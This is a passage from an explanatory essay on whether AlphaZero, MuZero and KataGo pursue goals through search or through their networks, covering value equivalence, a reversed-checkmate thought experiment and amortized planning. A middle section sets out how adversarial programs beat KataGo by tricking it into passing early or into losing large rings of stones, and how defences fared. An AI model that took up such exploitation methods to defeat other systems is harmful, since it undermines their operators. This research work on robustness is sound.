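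This freedom is useful when a network has limited capacity. In small test problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues got better policies from value-equivalent models than from models trained to predict the next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise describes the advantage as being able to ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. What the model leaves out therefore depends on the goal it was trained for.

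MuZero may not leave out much. Grimm and colleagues point out that, of the systems they compare, only MuZero trains its model on many policies and many functions, because it must predict move probabilities as well as values. They suggest that this training may make the model capture most of what planning requires and may help explain MuZero's strength. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is unreliable for policies unlike those it was trained on.

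### A thought experiment: checkmate loses

Suppose that after AlphaZero has finished training, someone changes only the code that scores terminal positions, so that the player who delivers checkmate loses. Draws, the way the pieces move, and the network's weights all stay the same. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose AlphaZero has two legal moves. Move A gives checkmate immediately. Move B leads to a leaf with a value of +0.2 for AlphaZero, and later evaluations in that branch average about the same. The policy head gives A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1.

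Before the edit, every visit to A returns +1 and the search plays A. After the edit, every visit returns −1. With the selection rule from earlier and c = 1.5, the scores after one visit to each move are

A: −1 + 1.5 × 0.9 × √2 / 2 ≈ −0.05

B: 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √2 / 2 ≈ 0.31

The next simulation goes through B. The search still visits A occasionally because of its large prior, but after 800 simulations A would have only about 30 visits, and the program plays B. The raw network has the same weights and receives the same board as before, so it still puts 0.9 on A, gives checkmate and loses.

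By the devaluation criterion, the search's choice looks goal-directed and the raw network's looks like a habit. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the edit changed a number that the search uses, while the network has no input for the payoff. The raw network's failure shows that its move does not depend on the current payoff. The network could still be computing how to reach checkmate, like a player who had not heard about the new rule.

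In a quiet position with two sensible moves, evaluations beyond move C might average +0.6 and those beyond move D −0.3. If no simulation reaches a terminal position, the edited code never runs, and the search plays C, as it would have before the edit.

The +0.6 is a forecast of how the game will end if both players try to give checkmate. It was a good reason to play C under the old payoff, but it may be a bad one now that the payoff has changed. The search still compares moves as thoroughly as before, but it ranks them by their expected results under the old payoff.

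A few mates deeper in the tree would not be enough to bring C's average below D's. More than 56% of the evaluations beyond C would have to be mates delivered by AlphaZero, each worth −1. But the search steers away from those mates as soon as it finds them, which keeps C's average close to 0.6. AlphaZero would therefore build up a crushing attack, as it always has, and then avoid delivering mate.

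Shah's tic-tac-toe program did not have this problem when three in a row became a loss, because it searched every line of play to the end and never needed an estimate. A chess search with unlimited time could do the same. AlphaZero's search therefore adapts better to a new payoff when the end of the game is closer.

### Why reversing the value head is not enough

An obvious repair is to multiply the value head's output by −1. C then scores −0.6 and D scores +0.3, so the search switches to D.

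If v is the expected result when both players try to give checkmate, then −v is exactly the expected result under the new payoff if they keep playing the same way. But −v is the wrong estimate for players who know that checkmate loses, because they will stop trying to deliver it.

In an ending where White has a king and queen against a bare king, White can force mate under the normal rules, so v is close to +1 and the reversed value is close to −1. But the right value is about 0, because the game should be a draw: White can shuffle the queen around or give it away, and Black has nothing to mate with.

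In other positions even the sign could be wrong. To win under the new payoff, a player has to force the opponent to give checkmate, which composers of chess problems call a selfmate. This usually takes a lot of material, so a big material advantage may be worth having under either payoff, as long as the opponent has enough left to give mate.

The priors would also still assign high probability to moves that were good in the old game. A long enough search can overcome bad priors, but it wastes many visits first. A full fix requires retraining on self-play games in which both sides play for the new result.

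Some smaller changes of goal are easier. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), all Leela Chess Zero networks since July 2019 have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. This helps when a player must win the last game of a match, so that a draw is as bad as a loss. Suppose one position offers a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, and another offers 35%, 65% and 0%. On the usual scale, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, they score 0.30 and 0.35. If a draw counts as −1, they score 0.00 and −0.30, so the first position becomes the better one. AlphaZero's value head combines the three probabilities into one number, from which they can't be recovered. But even Leela's probabilities would describe games in which both players valued a draw as half a win.

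### The same change in MuZero

The edit that made AlphaZero's search switch from A to B would not change MuZero's move, so MuZero's search would fail a test that AlphaZero's passes. MuZero's network has learned in training to score this checkmate as a win, so move A would still get a value close to +1, and MuZero would play it and lose.

Its programmers could reverse the value output without retraining. A would then score about −1 and B −0.2, and the search would choose B. The reversed value is correct for a finished game, because no further play can alter the result, but for every other position it has the same fault as in AlphaZero.

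Value equivalence helps to show which part of MuZero this repair leaves intact. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that gives the right updates for certain functions also gives them for any weighted sum of those functions. So in a board game, a model that is exact for v is also exact for −v under the same policies. But the new game requires a different function, the value when both players avoid giving mate, and the model is not guaranteed to be accurate for that function or for the moves such players would make.

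The programmers could also restore part of the rule-based scoring that MuZero removed from the search. The real board is available at the root, so they could try each legal move there and score any immediate mate by the new rule. They could not easily do this deeper in the tree, where a hidden state may not correspond to any position the rules could be applied to.

In Atari games, the model predicts rewards, which someone could edit. They could reverse the sign of every predicted reward along a path, but the value estimate at the leaf would still be based on the original scoring. To penalise one particular event, such as eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, they would need to know which event the model was predicting, and the reward prediction is only a number that does not identify the event.

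### Tests on trained systems

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) ran a real experiment of a similar kind, using an approach borrowed from neuroscience to test how MuZero adapts when a reward loses its value. They used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Reaching the top gave a reward of 4 points, and coming almost to rest at the bottom gave 2.

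After MuZero had learned to go to the top, the experimenters cut the reward there to 1. They then continued its training, but only from starting points so close to the top that the cart could not avoid finishing there. MuZero could learn about the new reward but got no new experience of the rest of the track. An ideal planner would combine the new reward with what it had already learned about the track and head for the bottom from then on.

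The team measured how much additional training on the whole track each method needed before it reliably did so. On their scale, where 0 is ideal, the best version of MuZero scored 2.24 and a standard model-free method scored 7.30. So MuZero adapted much better than the model-free method, but not immediately. Doubling the search from 50 simulations to 100 made little difference.

The value estimates seem to be part of the reason. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that MuZero trains its values on targets stored with earlier experience. For the parts of the track that it did not revisit, those targets still reflected a reward of 4. (Schrittwieser and colleagues also describe a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches old positions again with the latest network, so its targets would not stay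 frozen in the same way.)

Wan and colleagues also compared simple programs that stored everything in tables. Two had the same kind of model and the same one-step lookahead. One used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, while the other updated only the value of the state it was in. Both learned the original task equally well, but only the first adapted when the reward changed. The other mostly wandered back and forth and got no reward. Using a model to choose actions was not enough, because the stored values also had to be updated to reflect the new reward.

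In these experiments the weights or tables kept changing. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, came closer to the thought experiment by freezing the network. However, they changed the effects of actions and kept the goal the same, so they tested causal adaptation.

Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero to cross an eight-by-eight maze from one corner to the opposite one. Two walls ran across the maze, each with a gap at one end. During training, one gap was on the left and the other on the right, in either order. They then moved the gaps. The search had an accurate simulator of the new maze, but the network received only the player's coordinates, so its output for each square was the same wherever the gaps were.

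Standard AlphaZero did worst when both gaps had switched sides, and its results hardly improved even with a relatively large search budget. Removing the policy head's priors helped in some of the other mazes, but performance remained far below what was possible.

The value head still gave high estimates to squares that used to lie on the best route. When a simulated move runs into a wall, the player stays put, and the only penalty is a 5% discount for the lost step. After ten bumps, an estimate of 0.8 has fallen only to 0.48, so the search can keep returning to the same dead end for a long time.

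Tamassia and Böhmer's modified version, Extra-Deep Planning, uses the same network but changes the search. It drops the exploration bonus, keeps the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and cuts off any line that returns to a square it has already visited. This version played almost optimally in every maze, even with a small budget. Without loop blocking, its score fell to around zero in the reversed mazes at every budget they tried in that comparison. In one case, even with 512 nodes, the search got stuck in the corner where the gap used to be.

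So a better search can compensate for a network's outdated outputs, at least in a maze with 64 squares. The modified search succeeds by reaching the goal, where the environment supplies the true reward and the old estimates no longer matter. A chess search with the payoff reversed would rarely reach the end of the game from a quiet middlegame position, however well it avoided loops, so it would keep choosing C over D.

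## The argument that the search is the agent

Given enough simulations, even the search in the reversed game would stop preferring C to D, because it would eventually reach the ends of the games beyond them. The case for calling the search the agent relies heavily on this possibility. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A system pursues a goal if, when it has to choose, it compares what its options lead to and takes the one with the best outcome.
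2. In AlphaZero, only the search does this. The network turns a position into move probabilities and a score in a single forward pass.
3. With enough simulations, the search settles on the best move under the actual rules, whatever mistakes the network makes.
4. So the network affects how soon the search finds that move, but not which move it is.

If this is right, the search has the goal of winning and the network only speeds it up. The argument depends on the assumption that the network does not compare continuations inside a forward pass. Whether trained networks do this is a factual question. The rest of the argument is disputed even if the assumption is true.

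### The network as a cache

The writer Gwern Branwen defended the argument in an online exchange with Turner. Turner had argued that a trained network does not optimise reward. Reward changes the network's weights during training, which may produce a network that does well without seeking reward. Gwern complained that this reasoning covered only systems that do not plan, and that Turner treated AlphaZero as an awkward exception. Turner agreed that the original essay covered only model-free learning, but thought its lesson applied to AlphaZero too.

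Gwern's main point is that Monte Carlo tree search is asymptotically optimal, meaning its choice approaches the best possible one as the number of simulations grows without limit. Suppose a move leads to a lost position, but the value head scores it 0.6. That score is the move's entire average after one visit, but only one of 1,000 scores in the average after 1,000 visits, and the rest come from later positions. Those scores may also be wrong, but more visits dilute them in the same way, until the search reaches finished games, which the rules score.

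Gwern describes the network as "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm". A cache stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Adding one to a function doesn't change what the function computes. By the same reasoning, a search that uses a network to save time still has the goal it would have had without one.

AlphaZero's network is only loosely comparable to a cache. An ordinary cache returns answers that the program has already computed, whereas the network also produces outputs for positions that no search has visited. The value head learned from game results, not from searches, so its output is closer to a forecast than to a stored calculation. That forecast can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar position, and the program acts on it until the search gets far enough to correct it.

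Gwern also cites evidence from how these programs play. Because only the result counts, they give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that valued territory for its own sake would try to keep it. KataGo, by contrast, estimates the winning margin as well as the chance of winning. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a match report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo keeps pressing for a bigger lead where AlphaGo would have played safe.

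This is good evidence that AlphaZero's goal is not material or territory, but much weaker evidence that the goal resides in the search. The value head learned from the same wins and losses that the search counts, so one would expect the raw network to give up territory for safety as well.

### Trying out moves without making them

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, gives the argument some philosophical support. Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one of their experiments, food hangs on a long string below a raven's perch. To reach it, the bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it underfoot, and repeat. Some birds do this on their first trial, and one explanation is that they ran through the sequence mentally before acting.

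Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a kind of "mental scenario building". The program can consider a move without committing to it, and can reject the move if the simulated games go badly. The exploration bonus also leads the search to moves that the policy network does not recommend, so AlphaGo can assess a move it never tried in training. Dennett calls animals that test ideas internally in this way "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper.

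On this account, the search contributes to goal-directedness in a way that a store of past successes could not. But Halina credits AlphaGo as a whole with the ability, and stresses how much the simulations depend on what the networks have learned. Planning fails when what they have learned does not fit the game. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a scoring bonus. Human players can adapt to such a variant fairly easily, but AlphaGo could not.

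The comparison also fits AlphaGo, with its rollouts, better than it fits AlphaZero. A raven that imagines pulling up the string imagines getting the food, but in the middle of a game AlphaZero's search usually reaches only a position that the network scores highly.

### Turner's objection

Turner's reply to Gwern starts from this difference. AlphaZero's value head learns from reward, and the search then looks for moves that lead to high values. But the trained system as a whole need not be optimising reward, because the value head learned to recognise whatever accompanied reward during training, and the search may be optimising for that instead. Turner calls this a "historical reinforcement correlate" and gives as examples winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger".

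Turner accepts that some systems do optimise reward. Examples are a program that works backwards from every possible ending of the game, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by considering every environment a computer could simulate. Turner says that most of the "optimization power" in these two systems, unlike in AlphaZero, comes from explicit search on an explicit reward.

Gwern's first answer was that the value estimates derive from the reward. This doesn't help much, because a correlate that the network learned from reward also derives from reward. The second answer was that the search corrects the estimates sooner or later. Gwern said it was baffling to conclude, merely because the network sometimes misjudges a position, that the system doesn't care about reward.

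Turner's list of correlates includes winning, so a program that pursued winning and not the reward number would be an example on Turner's side. It would still have the goal of winning, so this part of the dispute doesn't matter here. The location of that goal depends on whether the search could be optimizing for a stand-in for winning, such as the value head's score.

The version of chess in which checkmate loses partly supports both Gwern and Turner. When a mate is available on the next move, the search follows the current scoring, as Gwern would expect. In a quiet position, it follows estimates learned under the old scoring, which is closer to Turner's picture. "Optimization power" has no agreed measure, but a rough one is the share of evaluations in the tree that come from the rules. That share is close to zero in the opening and can be large in a short endgame. By this measure, Turner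 is right about most moves in most chess games, and Gwern's case depends on how quickly additional search would change the program's choice.

### How much search a correction takes

The selection rule gives a rough answer for a good move that the network neglects. The search first tries the move when its exploration bonus makes up for its lower Q. Let P be the move's prior, N the number of visits to the position, and Δ the gap between the best move's average and the value that the program gives to an untried move. Ignoring the best move's own bonus, which is small by then, the first visit comes when

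c · P · √N > Δ, or N > (Δ / (c · P))²

With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.5, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 1,100 simulations. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 111,000 simulations, and with a prior of 0.0001, about 11 million.

The search takes much longer if the move works only when the same player follows it with a second neglected move. Suppose both moves have a prior of 0.001 and the first keeps averaging 0.5 below the best move. After N simulations, the first move has received only about 0.003 × √N visits. The search doesn't try the second move until the first has 111,000 visits, which takes roughly 1.4 × 10^15 simulations. At AlphaZero's 60,000 positions a second, that is more than 700 years.

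These numbers are deliberately unfavorable, and a good network rarely gives such a low prior to a move that matters. But they illustrate the errors that are hardest for the search to correct, in which the policy head gives the right move too low a prior and the value head overestimates the alternatives.

The claim that the search converges on the best move is false for MuZero, even in principle. Unlimited simulations would produce a complete tree of the learned model's predictions, but the search would never check the model or the values against outcomes under the game's actual rules, so any errors in them would go uncorrected.

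### MuZero's search without its priors

If the network were only a cache, removing the priors should slow the search without changing its final answer. In a relevant experiment, Jinke He and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They then gave every action the same prior, which left the search free to explore in any direction. They also replaced the leaf values with random rollouts inside the learned model, to isolate what the model contributed. For comparison, they ran the same search on the true model of each task.

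In Cart Pole, the free search had some success with MuZero's learned model, but it did much worse than with the true model, even with many simulations. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With the priors restored, searching the learned model improved on the policy output alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but only slightly compared with searching the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never beat the policy output alone.

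The reason seems to be that the learned model is accurate mainly for actions MuZero would take anyway. The team took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model predicted rewards less accurately for less likely sequences. The priors therefore both save time and keep the search where the model is more reliable. In Cart Pole, the team checked this directly and found that the model made smaller errors along the paths searched with the priors than along those searched without them.

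The errors also limit what deeper search can achieve. Models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If the model undervalues a good plan, searching deeper in that model will not reveal that the plan is good.

These tasks are much simpler than chess, and the experiment removed the value estimates along with the priors, so it does not show how MuZero would play a board game without its policy output. It does count against extending the cache argument to MuZero, whose search depends on the network to model the environment as well as to guide where it searches.

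### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

AlphaZero and KataGo search using the game's real rules, so Gwern's argument applies to them more directly. The best evidence on how well their search corrects the network comes from attempts to beat KataGo by finding its weaknesses.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary program trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its tree search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit this one opponent without becoming good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it.

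The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. Search should correct this mistake fairly quickly, because the end of the game is only two moves away. But the attack still worked when KataGo used very little search, and the team blocked it by hard-coding when KataGo could pass.

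They then trained another adversary, which wins without relying on the game ending early. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. KataGo's stones now form a ring with the adversary's stones on both sides. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

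This "cyclic" attack won all 1,000 test games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 82% of 50 games at one million simulations a move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour a move even on high-end consumer hardware.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, as Gwern's argument implies, but about 2,400 times as much search reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and that confidence often dropped sharply just one move before the capture.

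One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training made it effective again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the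 board, with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. New adversaries beat all three defences. The table gives the results of cyclic attacks, including the December 2023 figures from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker differs from row to row, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Program under attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
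| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97.3% at 4,096 simulations | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some cyclic positions | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth-round attacker | – | 42% at 65,536 |
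| Transformer program | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The amount of search needed to correct an error depends on the error. The new attacker against the nine-round version won four games in five, but almost none when KataGo had eight times as much search. Other attackers still won about half their games or more at 65,536 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and its search applies the rule too. The attack still won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move, well above the number it needs to play at a superhuman level. This attack too became less effective with more search.

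KataGo has since moved to transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, describes them in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results against cyclic attacks, and the transformer result in the table gives reason to doubt that the new design alone will fix the weakness.

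In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senselessly, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported his remarks, uses the name AlphaGo loosely, so it is unclear which current programs he meant.

That same summer, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone head start. He apparently won by playing good Go, without a cyclic attack. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the win as a first.

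### Mistake or different goal?

Gwern could reply that KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misreads the board. A person who falls into a trap at chess is still trying to win, and Shimi makes the same point about AlphaGo when it loses to AlphaZero. The defeats would count against the argument only if they showed that KataGo was pursuing a goal other than winning.

Giving KataGo more search helps to distinguish a mistake from a different goal. If its goal were to build large rings of stones, for example, more search should make it better at building them, even if it lost more games. The results fit a misjudgement about whether the ring is safe, in which case more search should help KataGo foresee the capture and win more often.

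KataGo's win predictions are also consistent with the view that it is trying to win but misjudges the position. A program with some other goal should sometimes choose a line that its own search scores as lost, because that line serves the other goal better. KataGo instead predicts near-certain victory while it makes its mistakes, and the prediction drops when its search finds the capture.

Some evidence also comes from inside the network. The team that found the original attack compared the network's activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. A few channels in one layer responded very differently, and training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local way to judge whether a group is safe, one that does not carry over to larger groups.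 Since the transformer program has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

All of this counts against an exotic goal like ring-building, but it does less to rule out a subtler possibility, that the search aims for high scores from the value head. Those scores stay high while KataGo is making its mistake, so a program that aimed to win and relied on the scores would play the same moves as one that aimed for the scores themselves.

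We can separate these two by looking at what happens when the real result becomes available. Suppose someone altered the value head so that it gave +1 to positions in which the program has just been checkmated. AlphaZero would still avoid a checkmate within reach of its search, because the rules would score it as a loss. AlphaZero uses the value head's score as a substitute for the result and drops it once the result is known. MuZero, with the same alteration, would play toward the checkmate. AlphaZero would do so too if the checkmate were too deep for its search to reach and the faulty value head also gave high scores to the positions leading up to it.

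## Amortized planning: what the networks take over from search

Each round of training pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's results, so the network gradually takes over more of the choice of moves. Gwern compares the network to a cache that saves the search time, but if the network took over completely, the search would add nothing, and it would seem odd to say that the goal resides in the search.

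### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A **direct optimizer** solves each case when it comes up, as Monte Carlo tree search does by building a new tree for the decision at hand. An **amortized optimizer** learns from earlier cases and their solutions, then maps a new case straight to an answer. Collecting the solutions and training the network takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes only a forward pass, so the initial computation is spread ("amortized") over many uses.

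With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized optimizer would only make the best prediction of the solution that its data allows, and that data may contain only mediocre solutions. An amortized chess player would also have to train on millions of games, whereas a program that searches needs only the rules.

Millidge treats AlphaGo as a hybrid, with direct optimization at its core and amortized networks to make it efficient. On this view, the raw network is the amortized part running by itself.

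### An expert and its apprentice

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero's and called it expert iteration. A network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a slow but strong tree search (the "expert") and generalizes to positions the search never examined. The trained network then guides the next round of search, and the cycle repeats.

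They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert had no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations a move and judged positions by random play. The apprentice trained on 100,000 of the expert's decisions, and then on three more batches of the same size, using positions from the apprentice's own games. Playing without search, with a single forward pass per move, the finished apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the expert.

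After the first batch, the apprentice's preferred move differed from the expert's in 47.7% of positions. A second network, trained only on the expert's chosen moves, differed slightly less often (47.0%) but was about 50 Elo weaker. The apprentice had been trained on the share of visits that each move received, as AlphaZero's policy head is. When two moves are about equally good, their shares are similar and confusing them adds little to the training loss, so training can concentrate on decisions where a mistake is serious. The network therefore learns something about how much a choice matters as well as which move to play.

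When Anthony and colleagues used the apprentice to guide the search, the new expert won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the old expert's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

### When search improves the policy

Researchers call a step like this a **policy improvement operator**. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. The expected result under the new policy must be at least as high as under the current one from every position, and higher from at least one unless the current policy is already optimal.

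Moving probability towards better moves is guaranteed to improve the current policy if the exact value of every move under that policy is known. This guarantee does not hold when the values are estimates, as they are in AlphaZero. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that a policy can look better according to the search's values without being better in the real game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says that AlphaZero's search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

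Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) show in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that training can also fail because the search may not visit every move at the root. An unvisited move has a zero share of the visits, so training lowers its probability even though the search found nothing wrong with it. Oren and colleagues address uncertain values with an operator that gives less weight to a move's apparent advantage when its evaluation is unreliable. This operator improved the overall performance of an AlphaZero variant in chess and small-board Go.

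### The formula behind the visit counts

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximately solve a neat mathematical problem. Let q be the list of the moves' average values in the search, and let y be a list of probabilities, one for each move. The search approximately finds the y that maximizes

q · y − λ · KL(prior, y)

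The term q · y is the average value of a move drawn at random from y. The KL divergence, KL(prior, y) = Σ prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a)), measures how far y is from the network's prior. It is zero when y equals the prior and grows without limit as y's probability for a move that the prior supports approaches zero. So the first term shifts the solution towards moves with good expected results, and the second keeps it close to the prior.

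λ sets how strongly the search relies on the prior. It equals c · √N / (A + N), where N is the number of simulations, A the number of legal moves and c the constant from the selection rule. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values and less on the prior.

Suppose there are two moves with average values of 0.6 and 0.2, the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, and λ is 0.2. The solution has the form

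y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here α is about 0.724, which gives

y₁ = 0.1 / (0.724 − 0.6) ≈ 0.81

y₂ = 0.1 / (0.724 − 0.2) ≈ 0.19

The table compares this answer with a more cautious and a more extreme one.

| Probabilities y | Average value q · y | Penalty λ · KL | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
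| 0.81, 0.19 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.580 | 0.166 | 0.414 |

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains why the search ends up near this solution, which is essentially the one that gives every move the same selection score (0.724 for both moves in the example). The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks that move's exploration bonus, so the scores tend to level out.

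With c = 1.5, a λ of 0.2 corresponds to about 52 simulations. After 800 simulations, λ would be about 0.05 and the solution would be roughly (0.94, 0.06), if the averages had not changed. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) uses the same formula to describe MuZero's search.

Grill and colleagues also point out that some model-free methods solve problems of this form without a tree. During training, these methods push a policy towards higher-valued actions and penalize it for moving too far from the old policy. The resulting changes last and affect every position, whereas AlphaZero's search makes a similar adjustment for one position and discards it after the move. The search's distinctive contribution is therefore to get its values from a fresh tree of future positions.

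### The point at which search changes nothing

If the network copied the search's answer perfectly after each round, and λ and the averages in the example stayed the same, the first move's probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.81, then to 0.93 and 0.98, and would keep approaching 1. If the two moves had equal averages, the search would return the prior unchanged.

A policy that the search leaves unchanged is called a **fixed point**. By the formula, this happens when all the moves the policy gives any probability have the same average value. Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes training as converging towards such a point. A better policy also makes the search stronger, so the policy "chases this moving target".

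Play at a fixed point may still be imperfect. The averages could be equal only because the value head evaluates a position incorrectly, or the policy could give almost no probability to a better move that the search never tries. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that training stays tied to reality because someone eventually wins the game. Game results provide fairly weak correction for kinds of positions that self-play rarely produces, such as the rings of stones that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

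At a fixed point, the raw network and the full player would have the same move probabilities. An observer could not tell from their ordinary games whether the search was comparing outcomes and the network was reproducing the results, or whether the network was already planning in its forward pass and the search was producing the same move probabilities. As with Shah's two tic-tac-toe players, the observer would have to change the payoff or examine the computation to tell the difference.

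Current systems can be a long way from this point. The chess network Braun trained is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations a move, on Braun's own benchmark scale. Search still adds a great deal of skill, although it could do that whether or not the network had a goal of its own.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other. On the largest board, Jones also varied the size of the search tree during play from one node to 512.

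For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed about a fifteenth as much computation during play to keep the same rating. This held down to a search tree with a single node, where there is no look-ahead outside the network.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across every position that might arise.

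The 15-for-10 rate comes from small networks and a game in which Jones's program could learn perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card. Later work also used small games. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a new type of curve to Jones's data and accurately predicted how strength changed with the size of the search during play. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago. If their results carried over to Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger would have made AlphaZero stronger for the same training time. They noted that smaller networks still have the advantage of needing less compute during play.

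An exchange rate between training and search, measured in Elo, covers only playing strength. Training a chess network ten times as long under the normal rules would not teach it to avoid giving checkmate in a variant where doing so loses.

### Training a network beyond its teacher

The policy heads discussed so far learned by copying a search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a chess network that had learned this way and tried to improve it by training it on its own games, without any search. The network was Chessformer, a 191-million-parameter model from Leela Chess Zero, which they consider the strongest of the recent networks that play with almost no search. That group includes a network DeepMind trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

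They argue that copying a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, for two reasons. Visit shares are only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. The training positions also come from games played with search, whereas the weaker raw network reaches different positions.

In the new training, the network plays both sides and chooses each move from a single forward pass. The value head then scores the position before and after the move, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. If the score is 0.55 for the player before the move and 0.35 for the opponent after it, the move has raised the player's expected score from 0.55 to 0.65, so training makes that move more likely. When the game ends, its outcome provides the true result.

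A penalty keeps the network from neglecting moves to which the original network gave substantial probability. It is the same KL divergence as in Grill and colleagues' formula, with the original network's policy in place of the prior. Without it, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first two moves by each side.

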